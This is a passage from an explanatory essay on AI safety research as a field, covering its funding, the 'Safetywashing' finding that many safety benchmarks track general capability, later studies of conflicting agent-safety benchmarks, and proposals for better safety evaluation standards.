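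Public funding has followed. In 2023 America's National Science Foundation made the first grants from a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, and in 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. But the best-known private donor, Open Philanthropy, remains important. It has roots in effective altruism and is now called Coefficient Giving. Safety papers at the three leading conferences acknowledge it 120 times, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten papers. Philanthropists also helped to pay for the first NSF grants, so public funding is not entirely independent of the movement.

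### "Safetywashing"

Machine learning researchers settle most arguments with benchmarks, so safety researchers who want to change the field need good ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether existing safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety. They used three steps:

1. They scored a set of language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that each test counted equally.
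2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single "capabilities score" explained about 71 percent of the variation among the 26 chat models they tested.
3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score.

The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means both tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

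| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite a trick | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

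Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of AI safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they blame it on public relations, researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research.

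"Around half" depends on what they chose to count. They included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because its creators hoped it would help people study how to supervise advanced AI. Few people would call a high score on GPQA evidence that a model is safe. They also go too far in concluding that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for machine learning research. A poor benchmark for honesty shows that researchers have not yet measured honesty well, and doing better might require some theory.

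### Why the correlation matters to a challenger

The scores in this table are invented. Four companies each release a model. Model B's developer has spent money on safety that model D's developer has spent on making its model larger.

| Model | Capability | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 58 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 90 | 70 |

Safety test 1 ranks the models in the same order as capability, so its correlation with capability is 1. Model D ranks first although its maker neglected safety, and B ranks third. A campaigner who wants D's maker to slow down cannot use this test, because it seems to show that D is the safest model on the market. Anyone who wants to beat D on this test would probably need to build a more capable model.

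For test 2, with the models ranked from lowest to highest, A, B, C and D rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 2, 4, 1 and 3 on safety. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares sum to 10. For n models the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 60/60, or 0. B ranks highest on safety, so its maker can show the result to customers and regulators, while D's maker has to explain why the most capable model came second.

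Neural network researchers overturned the old ranking because they could win on a test their rivals already accepted. To do the same, safety researchers would need a test that the incumbents accept even though size no longer guarantees them a win.

A strongly negative correlation between safety scores and general capability causes a different problem. A model does well on WMDP if it lacks dangerous knowledge, so the easiest way to get a good score is to build a model that knows little. The test is useful for checking whether a company has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model, but using it to rank companies would reward those that failed to build capable models.

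### Better measurement since 2024

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since two tests of bias can examine different kinds of bias. But it means that a company can often find a test on which its model looks good.

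The history of BBQ, a test of social bias, suggests that companies have been slow to change. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In half of the questions, the passage does not contain the answer, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. In the other half it does, so the model mainly has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −0.37 for the first half and 0.77 for the second, and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the second as a safety result. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that models' overall accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests. Companies often reported no other bias result for a new commercial model.

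A safety test for AI agents can rank a program that gives the same answer every time above real models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared four tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records the model catches. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

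Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so Llama may have looked safe partly because it was not capable enough to complete the tasks.

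Wang and colleagues openly report that an apparent trade-off between two of the tests disappeared when they included more models. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. Their other results, from models released in 2024 and 2025, could also change.

Some evidence is encouraging for safety researchers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than gains in general ability would predict. Researchers can therefore compete on safety separately from capability, although many of the usual tests do not score it separately.

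### Proposed standards

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and made ten recommendations, drawn largely from safety engineering. They found that 81 percent tested only risks researchers had already defined, and 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more serious harm from less serious harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the dividing lines.

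One recommendation is to multiply a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused about 95 percent of hateful requests and 85 percent of sexual ones. Sexual requests were about 40 times as common in a collection of real conversations, so by this formula the model would produce unwanted sexual content about 130 times as often as hateful content. (The published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs.) The formula ignores how much harm each answer does, which Yu and colleagues want researchers to measure separately.

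Navaie proposes a code for safety research as a whole. Its eight principles include independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. A four-level scale sets out how much researchers should disclose when full openness would reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret. The code would make it easier for outsiders to check claims that an AI system is safe, though it would not certify any system as safe. Navaie applied the code's scoring system to eight alignment papers, and they scored close to zero on recording uncertainty in a structured way.

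Getting anyone to adopt the code is difficult. A researcher who is alone in following it will publish more slowly than her competitors, and a lab that does so will reveal more than its rivals. Navaie recognises this and looks to institutions to solve it. A conference could require independent verification for every paper that claims a model is safe, so that no author would be at a disadvantage for complying. AAAI's track would be a natural place to begin, since its organisers already ask how researchers know that "an evaluation measures what it claims to measure".

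*Position* takes almost the opposite view of what the field needs. It argues that nobody can check whether a system is safe the way they can check a photograph's label, because people first have to agree on what safety means. Its remedies include several kinds of evaluation, long-term funding, and venues that protect work nobody can yet compare on a benchmark. Such venues would help researchers with new ideas, but they would also make it easier for the rest of the field to ignore those researchers.

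### A normal specialism?

There is a good case that AI safety has become a normal specialism. It has a track, prizes, courses, public grants and about one paper in twelve at two leading conferences. Most of the new authors have no visible tie to the movement that started it. Computer vision and robotics have similar arrangements, and nobody expects them to set the rules for the rest of machine learning.

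There is also a good case that the old ranking survives. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) argues that benchmarks calm disputes in machine learning by turning them into rankings, which lets researchers set deeper disagreements aside. This works best when everyone accepts the same test. Capability tests come close to meeting that condition because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, whereas safety tests often contradict one another. Researchers across the field therefore understand what a higher capability score means, but they dispute what the test measures when a paper reports a higher safety score.

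The two views are compatible, because a field can accept a new specialism without applying its standards to the others. The system card is the main exception, since it makes safety tests part of releasing the most capable models. But a lab can publish an alarming result in a system card and release the model anyway. At conferences, an author can report a large gain in capability, complete the checklist and win a prize without running any safety tests.
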